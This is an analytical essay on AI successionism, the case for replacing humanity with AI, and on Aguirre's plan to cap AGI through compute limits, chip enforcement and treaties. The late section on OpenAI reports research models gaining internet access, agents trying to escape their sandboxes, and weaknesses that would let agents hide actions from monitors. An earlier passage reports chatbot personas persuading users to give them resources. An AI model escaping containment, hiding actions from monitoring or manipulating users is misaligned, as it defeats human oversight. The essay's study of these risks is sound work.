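Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. Suppose people burn coal for profit and damage the climate. Most of those alive in 2200 would never have existed under a cleaner policy, so if their lives are worth living, the coal hasn't made them worse off. Nearly everyone still thinks burning it would be wrong. Shiller infers that we must care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, and he finds it hard to see why making the future worse should count while making it better doesn't. Most big policies both harm and benefit later generations,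 so if only the harm counted, hardly any would be acceptable.

He doesn't choose a theory to explain this, but the theories disagree about replacement. Suppose the same resources could support 10 billion humans with a well-being of 5 each, 10 billion AIs with 9 each, or 100 billion AIs with 4 each.

| Theory | What it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The sum of well-being | 100 billion AIs (400 billion units, against 90 billion and 50 billion) |
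| Average view | Well-being per individual | 10 billion AIs (9, against 5 and 4) |
| Person-affecting view | Effects on people who will exist whatever we choose | No reason to replace anyone |
| Sufficiency view | Whether each individual has a good enough life | If 5 is enough, the humans and the 10 billion AIs come out equal |

The person-affecting view blocks Shiller's argument, but it also makes coal pollution hard to object to. He calls the idea that we owe little to future generations extreme. The sufficiency view is harder for him to dismiss. Under it, polluters act wrongly if they leave later generations without a decent life, but parents may have a child who will live decently even if they could have had a happier robot. Its drawback is that it gives no reason to object to pollution that turns splendid lives into adequate ones.

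The fifth premise also depends on what people count as a loss. For someone who badly wants humanity to continue, ending it is a great loss, however comfortable the last generation is. Danaher gives Shiller some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that our lives could have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide them. But human children provide them too, so Danaher's argument gives us a reason to have artificial offspring without giving us a reason to stop having human children.

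### Who wants a successor

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on what he calls the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella said Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

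Vox found several views among the guests. Transhumanists want some version of humanity to continue, with longer lives, better minds and eventually mind uploading. Posthumanists want humanity to give rise to descendants that leave it behind. Successionists regard AI as the rightful heir and think it wrong to restrain AIs or even to align them with human values. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI and let it direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher at a large AI company would be content if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

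The proposal shares the transhumanists' hopes for enhancement, but it adds a restraint on separate minds that many of them would not accept.

Vox calls successionism highly influential, but influence is difficult to judge from a guest list. The article also cites investors who like effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Some of those investors may share that view, and others may just want faster technology.

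### What would make it worthy

In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, Faggella describes the series as being about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". A successor would have to be conscious, because he thinks the capacity for experience and moral value may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame that humanity carries for now, which an AI that beat people at every task but felt nothing would let go out. The successor should also keep expanding what minds can do and experience, a capacity he calls *potentia*.

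His guests have proposed different successors. In *Martin Rees*, the British astronomer says that we should step aside if the machines are conscious. In *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith proposes a wiser civilisation helped by AI. Such a civilisation could presumably still include humans.

People could check some of these properties, for example by watching an AI for years to see whether it kept acquiring new abilities without help. But consciousness has no accepted test, and good character is hard to test in a mind that knows what it would gain by passing. Kulveit warns in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though hardly anyone would want those personas running the future.

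Faggella makes the problem worse by hoping for kinds of value that humans could never imagine. If people can't understand what makes a successor's life good, they can't look for it, and so have no way to tell a worthy successor from a convincing fraud.

Faggella told his audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he and Koetsier discuss a gentler possibility, "post-human bliss through advanced simulations". Life inside might be pleasant, but people there would no longer decide anything outside the simulation, and they would depend on a successor that could switch it off.

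### The chance that nobody is there to benefit

Shiller admits that artificial consciousness is probably his most controversial assumption. He argues briefly that a good enough artificial copy of a brain would act as we do, and that it would then be hard to deny that it has experiences. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues instead that consciousness depends on our being living organisms, so computation may not be enough. On that view, conscious AI is unlikely if AI keeps developing as it is now, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

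Suppose an AI's life would be *k* times as good as a human's if the AI were conscious, and worth nothing otherwise. If the probability that the AI is conscious is *p*, its life has an expected value of *pk* human lives, so replacement looks better only when *p* is greater than 1/*k*. If AI lives would be ten times as good, that probability has to exceed 10%. Someone who followed this rule and expected lives a million times as good would replace humanity even if the chance that the successors felt anything were only slightly above one in a million.

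Few people would accept that, and they have a good reason. If engineers used the wrong theory of consciousness, it would be wrong about every AI they had built on it, so the errors would not average out across the population. Humanity would be betting all future experience on one theory.

Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could know whether a machine was conscious. But he points out that better science might remove this doubt, so it doesn't settle the moral question. The doubt is therefore a reason to wait, but not to refuse for ever.

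### Pressman's one-in-three estimate

John David Pressman, who writes about AI, has estimated the chance that AIs which took over would be successors we could recognise as valuable. He thinks it would be an atrocity to bring about a murderous takeover on purpose. But he also thinks such a successor would be far better than a machine that turned everything into something worthless, and that this should affect how much risk from AI people are willing to accept. He gives a probability for each of six traits:

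- The AIs are conscious: 0.8.
- There are several of them, so each has others to care about: 0.9.
- They care about each other: 0.99.
- They get bored, and so don't repeat one thing for ever: 0.9.
- They avoid wireheading, which means tampering with their own reward signal instead of doing anything worthwhile: 0.8.
- They keep actively learning: 0.9.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about a 0.46 chance of a future with all the traits. Pressman lowers this to about one third because his list is incomplete. He also multiplies the six chances of failure and gets a 4 in 10 million chance of a future with none of the traits. He advises readers to take the figures seriously but not literally.

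One reader asked whether the traits have to be independent for this calculation to work. They do, unless each figure already accounts for the earlier ones. An AI that never gets bored may also stop learning, and one that wireheads may stop caring about anybody. If the six figures are separate estimates, the chance of getting all the traits could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.80, depending on how the traits are linked. The chance of getting none could be as high as 1%, which is 25,000 times Pressman's figure.

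Other readers objected that a future missing just one trait might lose nearly all its value. Most people would see very little worth in a civilisation of brilliant, affectionate and curious AIs if none of them felt anything. This objection does not affect the one-third estimate, which already requires all the traits, but it changes the significance of the tiny second figure. In Pressman's calculation, about 54% of futures have some of the traits but not all, and if these readers are right, most of those would be nearly worthless too.

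Pressman uses the estimate to compare two risks. He supposes that a 30-year pause in AI carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilisation, and that building AI carries a 10% chance of a murderous successor whose future would be worth 70% of ours. If only long-run value counts and the collapse is a total loss, the expected loss from the pause is 15%. The expected loss from building AI is 3% if the successor is certain to be worthy, and about 7.7% if it has a one-third chance of being worthy and is otherwise worthless, so Pressman would still build. If the risk of a takeover were 20%, the second figure would rise to 15.3% and the pause would be the better choice. His conclusion depends at least as much on his guesses about war and takeover as on the six traits.

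### A decision that nobody could reverse

If a good future could last a billion years, waiting a thousand years to study possible successors would use up a millionth of it. Handing over to the wrong mind could lose all of it, with nobody left to correct the mistake. On these figures, the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a disastrous choice by more than one in a million.

This assumes that humanity survives the wait. At Pressman's figure of a 15% chance of collapse every 30 years, the chance of getting through a thousand years without one is less than half a percent. Someone who believed that would have a strong reason to hurry. Even Panickssery, who prefers her own kind, accepts in *Why I am not a successionist* that people should try to build a worthy AI successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable.

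Kulveit accepts that some future version of humanity might want to hand over, but he thinks people should become much wiser, individually and collectively, before deciding. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treating it as support for any succession that competition happens to produce.

### Whether the belief is popular because it is comforting

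Kulveit also argues that successionism spreads because it relieves discomfort among people who build AI. Many of them know the argument that AI could end in catastrophe, and they want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of being on the wrong side of history, and used to technology making life better. These thoughts are uncomfortable to hold together. Believing that AI is humanity's worthy child removes the discomfort, because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and the loss of human control as progress. Kulveit expects people to keep recombining old ideas until they find versions that provide this relief, whether or not they are true.

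He offers this as an account of how ideas spread and gives no survey or experiment showing that builders adopt successionism for this reason. One could test it by checking whether AI researchers who worry more about catastrophe are more likely to become successionists than equally well-informed people in other jobs.

One commenter on the essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit believes successionism is false, but he says the essay isn't about its truth. How a belief began doesn't settle whether it is true. Someone who took up Shiller's argument to feel better about their job could still be right.

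Kulveit's explanation does make expert support for successionism weaker evidence that it is right. If many AI researchers become successionists, outsiders might assume that the researchers have understood something others haven't. Outsiders should be slower to assume this if the belief is also very convenient for the researchers.

### Could enhanced humans have the same goods?

Shiller gives two replies to the suggestion that people should improve themselves instead. Human bodies and minds were not designed for easy repair, so removing their faults will probably be harder than building new creatures that lack them. And even perfected humans would need food, land and space, while artificial creatures might manage with far less.

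The reply about resources works against improved biological humans but not against emulations. If artificial minds can be conscious, as Shiller assumes, then presumably a copied human mind can be too, and it wouldn't need farmland. The reply also depends on his population ethics. On the average view, using fewer resources makes the future better only if the savings improve somebody's life. On the total view, it is enough if the savings make room for more creatures.

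The reply about repair is better. An engineer who can start afresh has more freedom than one who has to preserve a person, and AI has progressed much faster than brain copying. Still, Shiller's principle applies only when people can *greatly* improve the future. If edited emulations could eventually live almost as well as the best designed minds, the gain from replacement might be small. We would also lose little by waiting for them if a good future would last long enough and humanity could survive the delay.

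Doubts about consciousness weaken this answer. If consciousness requires a living body, emulations might lack it as well, and only biological enhancement would avoid that risk. But biologically enhanced people would still face the limits of brain tissue, and Shiller's point about food and land would apply to them.

Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, questions the argument that people should become posthuman because it would be better than their present state. If that were the only reason for enhancement, Shiller could answer that designed minds would be better still. Supporters of endless enhancement therefore need a further reason to prefer the human route, such as existing people's wish to become wiser themselves, or the chance to check each change before making the next.

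Humanity might not have to choose between enhancement and better minds. Forethought, a research organisation, published an essay that suggests a deal in which current values govern nearby space while distant places produce as much value as possible. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so AIs that could live elsewhere would gain very little by taking Earth. Shiller's premise about finite resources would then give almost no reason for human extinction. The deal would still involve creating top thinkers not descended from humans, and people on Earth would have to trust much more capable AIs to keep it.

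## Aguirre's proposal to stop short of general AI, and the pressure of competition

Successionists would hand the future to other minds on purpose, but Aguirre fears that humanity will do so without deciding to, because companies and governments are racing to build AI that none of them could control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence through rules about what nobody may build and ways to enforce them. Rivals would gain by breaking these rules, so his plan is a good test of whether the restraint could last.

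### What he would forbid and what he would allow

Aguirre takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without supervision, general if it can handle many kinds of task, including ones it wasn't trained for, and intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. He thinks people can probably manage systems with one or two of these properties. A system with all three could replace a person outright, and he expects it to lead to superintelligence because it could design better versions of itself.

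Aguirre's rules get stricter as a system combines more of the properties. They rely on safety cases, in which developers argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| System | Aguirre's examples | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in one property | GPT-4, AlphaFold | Nothing | Perhaps a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | MuZero, which taught itself board and video games | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
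| Strong in all three | Full AGI | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| Above the limits on computation | Superintelligence, in effect | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The plan doesn't ban AGI outright. A developer who could guarantee that an AGI was controllable could release it, and countries could agree to raise the limits on computation. Aguirre doubts that anybody could guarantee this with present methods. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do what the fern wants, but the fern couldn't follow what the company was doing.

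Aguirre argues on the Keep The Future Human website that tools could still provide nearly everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Engineers could also combine several limited systems into a capable one that people can understand. But Aguirre admits that greatly increasing a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two. A very capable general system that only answers questions may be easy to turn into one that acts on its own, so some permitted tools would be close to the forbidden kind.

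Aguirre lists human bioengineering, along with nuclear technologies and space weapons, among the things governments have already limited. Someone who wants humanity both to keep increasing its own intelligence and to avoid creating top thinkers not descended from humans might therefore have to argue with him about enhancement.

### Limits on computation, and who pays for harm

Aguirre would set absolute limits on computation, initially capping the total behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations and a system's speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. The first cap was higher than the total any AI had used when he wrote. By his figures, running at the second takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which were common at the time. A cluster running at that speed would reach the cap on total computation in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months.

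The count includes every network that contributes to an output, so a company couldn't escape the limits by splitting one AI into many cooperating networks. The count restarts when a human significantly changes the material. This looks like a loophole, because a company might have an employee edit the work at each stage and claim that every stage was separate.

Enforcement would rely on chips, which are far harder to copy than software. One company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another manufactures most of the chips themselves. Each chip could hold a secret key with which it signs messages, and this would allow several kinds of control:

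- Inspectors could check where a chip is. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that answers a signal within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
- A chip could refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster.
- A licence could cover a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until someone renewed it. Renewal could require signatures from several authorities.

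The United States would first ask companies to halt training runs above the limit, and would reserve the right to lift its pause if other countries didn't follow. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would oversee the limits, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement.

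For AGI below the limits, Aguirre wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can show that it was careless. If an autonomous agent emptied thousands of bank accounts, the victims could claim the full loss from either the developer or the company that hosted the agent, and those two would have to split the cost. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was small, weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable.

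Courts could apply such a law sooner than a new agency could write detailed standards. But the threat of a lawsuit can't deter anyone from risking a disaster that would leave no courts to hear the case, and Aguirre agrees that preventing the largest risks requires regulation.

### How long the gates would stay closed

Aguirre doesn't want the restriction to be permanent, and he thinks people may choose to build controllable AGI once they understand AI much better. They might even let machines run the world if they were convinced that the machines would do it better and treat people well. He wants humanity to make that decision after a global discussion. He therefore supports restraint for safety and to protect people's right to decide, and neither reason requires that top thinkers always descend from humans.

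He also expects the limits to become harder to maintain. He cites research finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AIs, a developer could achieve with about 10²⁵ operations in five years, and 10²³ in ten, what takes 10²⁷ today. His plan only starts to require reports at 10²⁵ operations, so the agency would have to keep lowering the limits to restrict the same capabilities. Aguirre thinks the plan would still provide valuable time, but a permanent restraint would have to do more than delay development.

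### What faster growth does to a small minority

People who hold back could lose out even to a very small rival. Suppose a group that hands everything to AGI owns 1% of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. The 3% figure is about the average growth rate of the world economy over the three decades before Bostrom (2009).

| Year | Share of wealth held by the fast group |
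|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 30 | 92% |
| 40 | 99% |

The fast group's wealth grows 30% a year and the slow group's grows 3%, so the fast group gains on the slow one by a factor of about 1.26 each year. At that rate, it takes about 20 years to close the initial 99-fold gap. Starting with 0.01% of the wealth instead of 1% would only double the time, to about 40 years. If the fast group started with 1% but grew only one percentage point faster than the slow group, it would still overtake after about 475 years.

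Everyone else becomes more than three times as rich during the forty years, so they might not notice a problem, but they lose their share of the decisions, including those about who gets land and energy.

The example needs growth of 30% a year to last only twenty years, so it doesn't matter that such growth couldn't last a century, which would multiply an economy by about 250 billion. A better objection is that the slow group starts with 99% of the wealth and presumably most of the soldiers, so it could tax the fast group or shut it down. It still has 91% of the wealth after ten years. The example therefore shows that the majority has to act early, when the fast group still looks small and useful, but not that restraint must fail.

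### Displacement that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people and tended to win fights over land. Although early farmers were sicker and worse fed, nearly everyone became a farmer over thousands of years, because hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

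Modern countries often accept competitive disadvantages, which seems to count against this picture. Assadi gives the example of strict regulation of nuclear power, which he thinks is generally safer than fossil fuels. But he suspects this freedom is temporary. It exists because people are now far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too fast for any one way of life to drive out the others. If growth and invention eventually slow down, more competitive ways of life could displace the rest.

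*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by Nick Bostrom, describes how selection might work on uploads. Those who spent their time on hobbies and jokes would earn less and make fewer copies of themselves than those who only worked. Uploads might also replace parts of their minds with more efficient modules until nothing conscious remained. All of this could happen without war or theft. These workers would all descend from humans, so a ban on separate minds wouldn't prevent it. Someone who wants humanity to keep growing smarter therefore has to worry about competition among enhanced people as well as competition from AI.

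Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to AI over a shorter period. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them:

- About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AIs did the work, wages would stop giving people money to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.
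- A state that taxes its citizens needs them to be productive, and its police and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated its police might be less responsive still.
- Harmful ideologies have so far needed living believers, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AIs could spread among themselves would have no such limit.

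Competition can cause this without anyone attacking anyone. A company replaces its managers because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its army because its neighbour has. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from an absolute loss, in which AIs outbid them for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. The growth example describes a relative loss. It could become absolute if land and energy stayed scarce, because prices depend on what the richest bidders will pay.

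*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that one institution probably won't make up for another's failure. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with generous payments, they can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. In a newspaper article summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, co-author David Duvenaud describes how people might experience the change. Their friends lose their jobs and struggle to find new ones, and they spend more and more of their own work accepting an AI's suggestions.

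*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption, which Aguirre's plan is meant to prevent. The scenario is therefore a forecast of what happens if nobody holds back. It does not prove that holding back is impossible, but Kulveit and colleagues explain that it would be difficult because companies that profit from AI will use the money to influence the governments that would have to stop them.

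### Whether tools would keep people necessary

If people keep their influence because others need them, stopping short of AGI might protect that influence. A doctor with an excellent diagnostic tool still has a job and can still go on strike. Aguirre cites economic models by Anton Korinek and others in which wages rise as machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines take over too much. He wants the early gains without the collapse.

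Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified version of the same kind of model, in which wages collapse *before* automation is complete. A rule that stopped machines from doing the last few tasks might therefore come too late to protect wages. Aguirre expects the tools he would permit to displace many workers over a period of years, and thinks some form of basic income would probably be necessary. That would bring back the problem of people depending on a state that doesn't need them, though in a milder form as long as humans still ran the economy.

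### When rivals would hold back

Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong cooperation between countries could have the same effect. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its neighbours and live as it liked.

He suggests multiplying the chances that each of these fails to appear. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30% chance, strong cooperation a 40% chance if there is no world government, and easy defence a 30% chance if there is neither. The chance of getting none of them is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. If Assadi is right that competition wins without any of the three, 29% is the lowest probability this person can consistently give to a future nobody chose. To get below 1%, they would need to raise each of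 the three chances to about 80%.

Aguirre's proposal relies on cooperation. He mainly argues that governments misunderstand what they would gain by winning the AI race. If humanity loses control of an AI, the American government and the Chinese Communist Party lose control of their countries too, so he sees the two countries as racing to decide "which nation superintelligence gets first".

A small example shows how much depends on whether governments believe this. Give each of two countries a score of 0 if both hold back, 10 if it wins a race, −10 if it loses one, and −100 if an AI takes over. Suppose a takeover has a 20% chance if one country races and a 25% chance if both do, with each equally likely to win. One country's expected scores are then:

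| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −28 |
| Race | −12 | −25 |

Neither country wants to race if the other holds back, so an agreement could last. But if one races, the other does slightly better by racing too. On these figures, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to be racing.

A government that is less afraid of a takeover has more reason to race. If the chance of a takeover is 10% with one racer and 12% with two, a one-in-eight suspicion that the rival is cheating is enough to make racing the better choice. At 5% and 6%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so inspection would not help. A treaty is therefore possible only if governments share a fear of losing control, and verification matters most to those that are only moderately afraid.

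A treaty can also reduce the gains from cheating. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* discusses ways the world could come to act as a single agent. One way, which needs no world government, is the spread of a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. If enough people accepted the code, refusing it would be a serious disadvantage. Aguirre's export restrictions would work similarly, since members would get chips and technical help that outsiders wouldn't. In the growth example, members would have to cut the fast group's growth from 30% to 3%, so mild sanctions wouldn't be enough.

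### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted a month at most. OpenAI said it had tightened security and barred internet access. Teams of its AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

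OpenAI's pause is some evidence that fear of losing control can stop even a leading company when stopping is expensive. But OpenAI paused to improve its containment and continue. It didn't need its rivals' consent, and nobody inspected them, so the pause is little evidence of whether competitors would keep a long agreement.

An inspection system that has to work for centuries would need to survive many ordinary oversights. For example, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. While testing its defences, OpenAI also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program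 for compressing data. Brotli's programmers had corrected the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, and had not released a new version.

The incident also suggests that Aguirre's plan would now have to start from a worse position than he intended. In March 2025 he could give GPT-4 as an example of an AI without much autonomy. Agents that look for ways to escape their own enclosure and find unknown software flaws are clearly autonomous, and some probably have all three of his properties. Governments would have to license or withdraw existing systems, which he warns is exceedingly difficult once people are using them.

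They might also have little time. Aguirre cited forecasters who gave an even chance of AGI, by some definition, within two to five years. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and it didn't depend on trust between China and the United States.

### The arithmetic of "for ever"

A permanent ban has to hold every year, so its risk of failure compounds, as it does over an endless series of risky enhancements. With a constant 0.1% chance of failing each year, the ban has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

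Now suppose the ban has a 1% chance of failing each year for the first fifty years, and that this yearly chance halves every fifty years. The yearly risks add up to 0.5 in the first period, 0.25 in the second, and so on, so their total never exceeds 1. The ban then has about a 37% chance of lasting forever, even though it starts with ten times the risk.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts for ever |
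|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 1 in 23,000 | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 47% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.1%, halving every 50 years | 93% | 90% | 90% |

If the risk falls over time, most of the danger comes early. In the third row, a ban that survives its first century has already passed through three-quarters of the total risk. Hoping that a ban will last "indefinitely" is therefore reasonable only if something keeps reducing the risk.

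Several things would raise the chance of someone breaking the ban. As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, breaking it would take fewer people and less money. Benson-Tilsen worries that enhancement would supply AGI projects with geniuses, and this concern applies for as long as enhancement continues. People born centuries later might also not know why anyone was afraid of AGI.

The ban could get safer for other reasons. Inspectors would learn from mistakes, and after a few generations, building such minds might become as unthinkable as selling slaves is in most countries today. The proposal's threshold would also rise as people got smarter, so an outlaw would have to build an increasingly intelligent mind to surpass humanity. This protection depends on humans improving faster than outlaws do, which is doubtful in the early decades, when each generation of enhanced children needs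 about twenty years to grow up.

Assadi discusses a more powerful way to make rules last, which is to have AGIs enforce them. Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AGI needn't age, error correction could preserve its goals exactly, and its owners could restore an earlier version if the goals drifted. But the ban might forbid these AGIs too. People could use weaker AIs as inspectors and keep the authority themselves, though these inspectors might miss clever violations.

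He also mentions advanced lie detection and very long lives for leaders. Lie detection is compatible with the proposal and would make treaties easier to verify. A leader who never died might keep a ban in place for centuries, but would also keep their other policies in place.

### Delayed cures

Aguirre admits that curing every disease would take longer without AGI, and he considers this a real drawback. He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone will get the benefits later if AGI proves safe. That is true if the wait is short, but about 60 million people die each year, and those who die during a long wait would miss those benefits.

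If AGI would prevent half of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths, equal to a little under 4% of the people now alive. Someone who cared only about deaths among people now alive should accept that delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about four percentage points. For a fifty-year delay, the threshold rises to about 18 points. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing.

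How many deaths a permanent ban would cause depends on what smarter humans with good tools could achieve. If they found the same cures fifty years later than AI would have, the ban would cause no more deaths than a fifty-year delay. If some cures required minds that humanity could never match, people would keep dying for lack of those cures as long as the ban lasted.

### Who controls the switch

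A body that can turn off any large computer in the world would be very powerful. Aguirre accepts that his plan could look like nationalising computing, but he considers it much safer than governments merging with the leading AI companies. Inspectors would see how much computation a company used, but not its data. Renewals could need the agreement of several authorities, so that no single government could switch off a rival's computers.

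These protections are fairly good while the rules apply only to a few giant data centres. Aguirre cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million today would cost about $80,000 in twenty years. Inspectors who now need to watch a few companies would have to watch universities and small businesses, and eventually people's homes. So the longer the ban lasts, the more intrusive it becomes, unless someone finds another way to detect dangerous systems. Assadi warns that attempts to stop competition from shaping the future could create serious risks, and permanent surveillance of all computing is a plausible example.

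### Rivals out of reach

A treaty works only between parties that can inspect one another. In a footnote, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem of competition recurs whenever civilisations from different planets meet. An alien society that had built separate minds might be far ahead of a humanity that had refused to build them.

Humanity could create such rivals itself by settling other stars. If a colony ten light-years away broke the ban, Earth would learn of it ten years later, and any reply would take at least another ten to arrive. In the growth example, the fast group overtook everyone else in about that time. A permanent ban would therefore require limiting settlement or sending along enforcers that nobody on Earth could supervise.

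It is less clear whether aliens are a reason to build separate minds now. Nobody has found any, and a superintelligence that humanity couldn't control might be just as dangerous as one from another star. If the nearest rivals are thousands of years away, humanity may have time to become much smarter first. Distant rivals are therefore a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against one that lasts a few centuries.

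### Hard to achieve, or not worth wanting

Competition, cheap computing and weak inspection make the ban hard to achieve. Delayed cures and permanent surveillance are reasons not to want it even if it would work. People often confuse these two kinds of objection and assume that a goal that is unlikely to last must also be a bad one. For example, farming spread because farmers outcompeted the people they displaced, who had good reason to prefer their own way of life.

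A ban can also be worth having even if it eventually fails. If its risk of failing were a constant 1% each year, it would last about a hundred years on average and have a 60% chance of lasting fifty. Millidge thinks enhanced humans would need roughly fifty years to grow up and work on alignment. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they still recommend measuring it and slowing it down.

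A failed ban could leave people worse off than no ban. While a ban lasts, chips and algorithms may keep improving for permitted uses. Whoever breaks it could then advance very far within months, leaving others no time to learn from weaker systems. The violator would probably also be someone willing to ignore everyone else's safety. This danger grows the longer the ban lasts. Governments could reduce it by slowing the production of advanced chips as well as limiting their use, though that would make many permitted tools more expensive.
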